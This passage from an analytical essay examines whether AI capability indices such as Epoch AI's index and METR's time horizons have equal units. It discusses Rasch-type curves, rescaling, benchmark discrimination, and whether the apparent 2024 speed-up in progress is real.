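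The choice between those two curves probably matters little overall. Lewis notes that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the systems' plain ranks, so most reasonable curves would give a similar chart. The choice can sometimes rest on evidence rather than convention. Chess ratings originally assumed a normal curve and switched to the logistic because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Equal units don't require a logistic curve, as long as every item shares the same curve.

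The difficulty is much greater if each benchmark has its own curve. A benchmark made of very easy and very hard items has a curve with a flat stretch in the middle, because systems of medium ability solve only the easy items. Shifting or stretching a logistic curve cannot produce that shape. If the analyst allows every benchmark a different rising curve, the scale gives only the order of the systems. The Epoch index is vulnerable to this problem because it uses average scores on whole benchmarks. According to Lewis, the data cover about 50 benchmarks and 200 systems, with most systems tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

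### Tests that follow the systems

People build benchmarks to separate the systems that exist at the time, so the benchmarks change along with the systems they measure. Lewis shows how this can mislead, using a scale made of ranks. If a company releases one large upgrade, the top rank rises by one, but if it reaches the same capability by the same date through 100 small releases, the top rank rises by 100, which makes progress look much faster.

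Something similar could happen with difficulty. If real progress slows while each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last, scores could keep rising at the usual pace. An item response model can detect this if enough systems take both the old and the new benchmarks, but only by assuming all the curves have the same basic shape. Schools face the same problem when they join tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, children seem to learn faster or more slowly as they get older, and Lewis sees little basis for deciding which is right.

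Combining many benchmarks may not cancel such distortions. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post that Lewis credits to Vaintrob, warns that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may amount to only about three independent observations. It also notes that a jump of 20 percentage points on a set of 300 mathematics problems could reflect either a broad improvement in mathematics or one new skill that solves 60 similar problems.

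### A perfect scale of the wrong thing

Lewis argues that even if researchers overcame all these problems and built a set of items that fitted the Rasch model exactly, they would have "the right ruler for the wrong thing". The scale would measure success on the questions, but the capability behind that success might be related to it by any rising curve.

Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose Bob almost as often. If we treat each hiring decision as a contest, the measured gap between Alice and Bob is much larger with the first employer, although neither of them has changed. Similarly, the best chess programs never lose to a person, so their odds of winning are practically unlimited, but few people would call them infinitely better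 at chess.

This objection applies when people interpret a gap on the scale as an amount of intelligence or general capability. It does not affect the table's claims about odds, which concern only success on the items. Those claims may be enough for a company that wants a system for tasks very similar to the test items.

Most readers who replied to Lewis did not defend the scales. One wrote that practically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another objected that temperature also involves a choice of scale, since thermometers based on different physical effects need to agree only at the points where their makers calibrated them to match. On this view, a scale is justified if it predicts outcomes that people need to know about. Lewis also uses the history of temperature, but he is less hopeful. Early thermometers roughly agreed because different liquids expand in nearly the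 same way, whereas one AI measure rises linearly and another exponentially.

Lewis also accepts that we sometimes know more than the order. Even without a unit of democracy, we can be confident that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. The order of AI success rates can provide the same kind of partial knowledge, as in the earlier 3×3 example.

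### The time-horizon example

METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, so it has a natural unit and a natural zero. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* therefore treats it as less problematic than an ordinary benchmark score. Lewis replies that minutes are a sound measure of time but not necessarily of capability.

His main example is the increase in horizon from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426 minutes gained in this one release would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the increase is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from one minute to 293 minutes. Epoch AI's index is consistent with the logarithmic scale. It puts Opus 4.6 five points above Opus 4.5, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

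The example uses an unusually large step, and Lewis concedes that horizons this long are very uncertain. At an 80% success rate, the same step equals only 40% of all earlier progress. But the conclusion does not depend on these two systems, because whenever a quantity doubles at regular intervals, the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth comes from how people work. The time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty relative to that person's ability, so steady gains in a system's ability would appear as repeated doublings of human time. Human response times tend to follow a lognormal distribution, which supports this explanation. METR found that its own engineers completed tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than the people it had hired for comparison, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only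 for a particular group of people.

If a different group took ten times as long on every task, all the horizons in minutes would be ten times larger, but the number of doublings between any two systems would stay the same, so the logarithmic scale is more robust. But the factor may vary across tasks. *WeirdML time horizons* notes that METR let people use language models on some of its research tasks, while the WeirdML estimates assume a researcher working without AI. Using AI could shorten some tasks much more than others.

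### What survives a change of scale

Minutes and log minutes are related by a monotone rescaling, a transformation that keeps the order but may alter the gaps. Suppose the longest horizon doubles every six months, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80 minutes:

| Scale | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Progress appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 10 | 20 | 40 | To speed up |
| Number of doublings | 1 | 1 | 1 | Steady |
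| Logarithm of the number of doublings | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 | To slow down |

Any measure that rises continuously can be rescaled so that its path is a straight line. We therefore cannot tell from ordinal data whether progress sped up.

Straight-line forecasts also change with the scale. Once the horizon reaches 80 minutes, a forecaster who extends the trend in doublings expects it to reach 640 minutes in a year and a half, while one who extends the latest gain of 40 minutes per half-year expects that to take seven years.

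An order-preserving rescaling does not change which system is ahead, when a system first passed a given level, or how long another group took to reach that level, so these claims do not require equal units. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by eight months does not require them either if it comes from comparing release dates, but it does if it comes from dividing a gap in points by a rate of progress.

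OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning systems (which work through a problem at length before answering), came out in September 2024 and has a value of 136.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 was the first system without such reasoning to pass this level, about five and a half months later. No monotone rescaling of the index can change that lag. The lag is still uncertain, because both systems' values have 90% intervals about five points wide.

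Predicted benchmark scores also stay the same when the scale is renumbered. A system at 150 points on the index is predicted to score 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 72% on ARC-AGI, whatever number replaces the 150.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The dispute over equal units matters in practice because Epoch AI treats changes in the slope of its index as changes in the speed of progress. Epoch's *FAQ* calls the scale linear and states that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It does not claim that everything else people care about is linear in index points. For example, when the index was launched, METR's time horizon doubled with roughly every five points.

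The claim of linearity depends on the assumed curve, not on a constant odds ratio. With the slopes in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a ten-point increase multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI, although the two benchmarks have the same difficulty.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index value began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the index's rate of increase went from roughly 8 to 15 points a year.

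Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data for four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and a combined mathematics scale. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest, predicted best. The line for reasoning systems started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch interpolated between releases, which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

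Changing the scale's zero or unit would not affect which of the eight curves predicts best, because all of them can adjust to the change. But the result depends on the spacing of the scale. If each point above about 127, roughly the leading value in April 2024, counted as 8/15 of a point, the trend in the index would be nearly straight.

Lewis thinks changes in the tests may explain the speed-up. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the time reasoning systems did. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and about twice as sharply when he removed the penalty on extreme estimates from Epoch's fit. If the newer tests favour the strengths of newer systems, the index would exaggerate their general progress.

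The index estimates a slope for each benchmark, so sharper benchmarks do not by themselves produce a false speed-up. The penalty could interfere with this correction. If the newer benchmarks are twice as sharp but the fit treats them as 1.5 times as sharp, gaps measured on them come out about a third too large. By this rough calculation, correcting the error would reduce a 90% speed-up to about 40%. Epoch AI's current method estimates from the data how much the slopes vary, and Epoch still reports 14 points a year for reasoning systems and 6 for the others.

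A change in what the benchmarks test is harder to correct. Suppose that reasoning improved faster after 2024 but factual knowledge did not. An index with many new reasoning tests would rise faster, while one based on knowledge tests would not. Each would be accurate for what it tests, but it would be a mistake to call either one a measure of general capability. Epoch acknowledges much of this when it warns that the three measures that show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

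The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, but this doesn't settle the disagreement because both sides can explain it. Epoch points out that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning systems. Lewis points out that WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination, so no change in the mix of tests could have changed the slope of its trend.

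### Do two similar trends confirm each other?

*METR time horizons now 10x year* uses the Epoch index as a check on the faster growth in METR's horizons. Lewis argues that both trends may be distorted in the same way. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the leading systems' raw scores began to rise faster after they passed about 25%, roughly where the short tasks end.

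Longer tasks could discriminate more sharply between systems because they require many correct steps in a row. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, while one with 98% accuracy per step completes it 36% of the time. The two systems are 0.70 logits apart on a single step and 0.98 on the whole task. If longer tasks work this way, steady improvement on single steps would look like accelerating progress once longer tasks dominate the score.

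When Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, its estimated horizon fell by about 25%. Removing those failures makes the system's fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A measure of ability should not fall because a system solved more tasks, so the result is good evidence that one logistic curve does not describe both short and long tasks.

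Lewis's analysis of the Epoch index is weaker evidence that the 2024 speed-up is an artefact, and he calls it far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may discriminate more sharply between systems, and the index may correct for this properly. Older benchmarks may also appear to discriminate less because most of the systems tested on them score near the top. Lewis did not refit the index on separate groups of benchmarks, and none of the readers' replies tests his explanation. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible model does not test it either, because the model also assumed equal discrimination.

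Error in the systems' locations seems less important than doubt about whether a point represents the same amount of capability across the scale. Epoch AI places GPT-3.5 at 118.6, with an interval from 104.3 to 122.2, and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Progress averaged 5 points a year from GPT-3.5's release in March 2022 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in June 2024, or 11 points a year if GPT-3.5 was really at the bottom of its interval. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, it averaged almost 18. The stated error in GPT-3.5's location therefore can't explain the speed-up between these three systems, but the interval does not account for the possibility that a point represents less capability at 140 than at 120.

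### Quantity, validity and precision

A claim about the size of an advance depends on whether the items measure a single quantity, whether that quantity is the one the evaluator intended to measure, and how precisely the scale locates each system. A standard error measures only the precision.

A small standard error does not establish that a test measures a single quantity. Suppose a test has 500 mathematics items and 500 coding items, all with difficulty zero. System A is one logit above the mathematics items and one logit below the coding items, and system B is the reverse. Each is expected to solve half the test, which gives an ability estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.06 logits. The two systems therefore get the same estimate, although A's odds of solving any mathematics item are 7.4 times B's and B has the same advantage in coding.

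Correlations between benchmarks do not establish whether language models have one underlying ability or several. The *ADELE technical blog* cites studies that found one, two and three abilities, and attributes the disagreement partly to the different systems they tested. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* shows that the same correlations can come from one general ability that affects every item or from two separate abilities that tend to rise together. Tests of additivity address the question more directly.

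Validity concerns whether a test measures the intended quantity. Stanford AIMS Lab calls a test valid if the intended ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. To look for evidence of validity, experts can check whether a "reasoning" test covers more than arithmetic. Researchers can compare coding scores with expert reviews of the code, or with how much a system helps developers. They can also change how a system is trained and see whether the scores respond as the theory predicts.

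Evidence from real work so far only loosely supports reading time horizons as a measure of usefulness. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to about five, the measured effect of AI on software developers in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats about the second figure. Both measures moved in the same direction, but nobody could have calculated the change in productivity from the change in horizon.

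More data can even make an invalid measurement more misleading. Suppose that some of the answers leaked into a system's training data and raised its apparent ability by 0.3 logits. The table shows how often a 95% interval would contain the ability that the evaluator meant to measure:

| Items at the system's apparent level | Standard error (logits) | Intervals that contain the intended ability |
|---|---|---|
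| 100 | 0.20 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | Practically none |

The estimate is equally wrong in all three rows. With 100 items, the interval is often wide enough to include the right value anyway, but with 10,000 it almost always excludes it.
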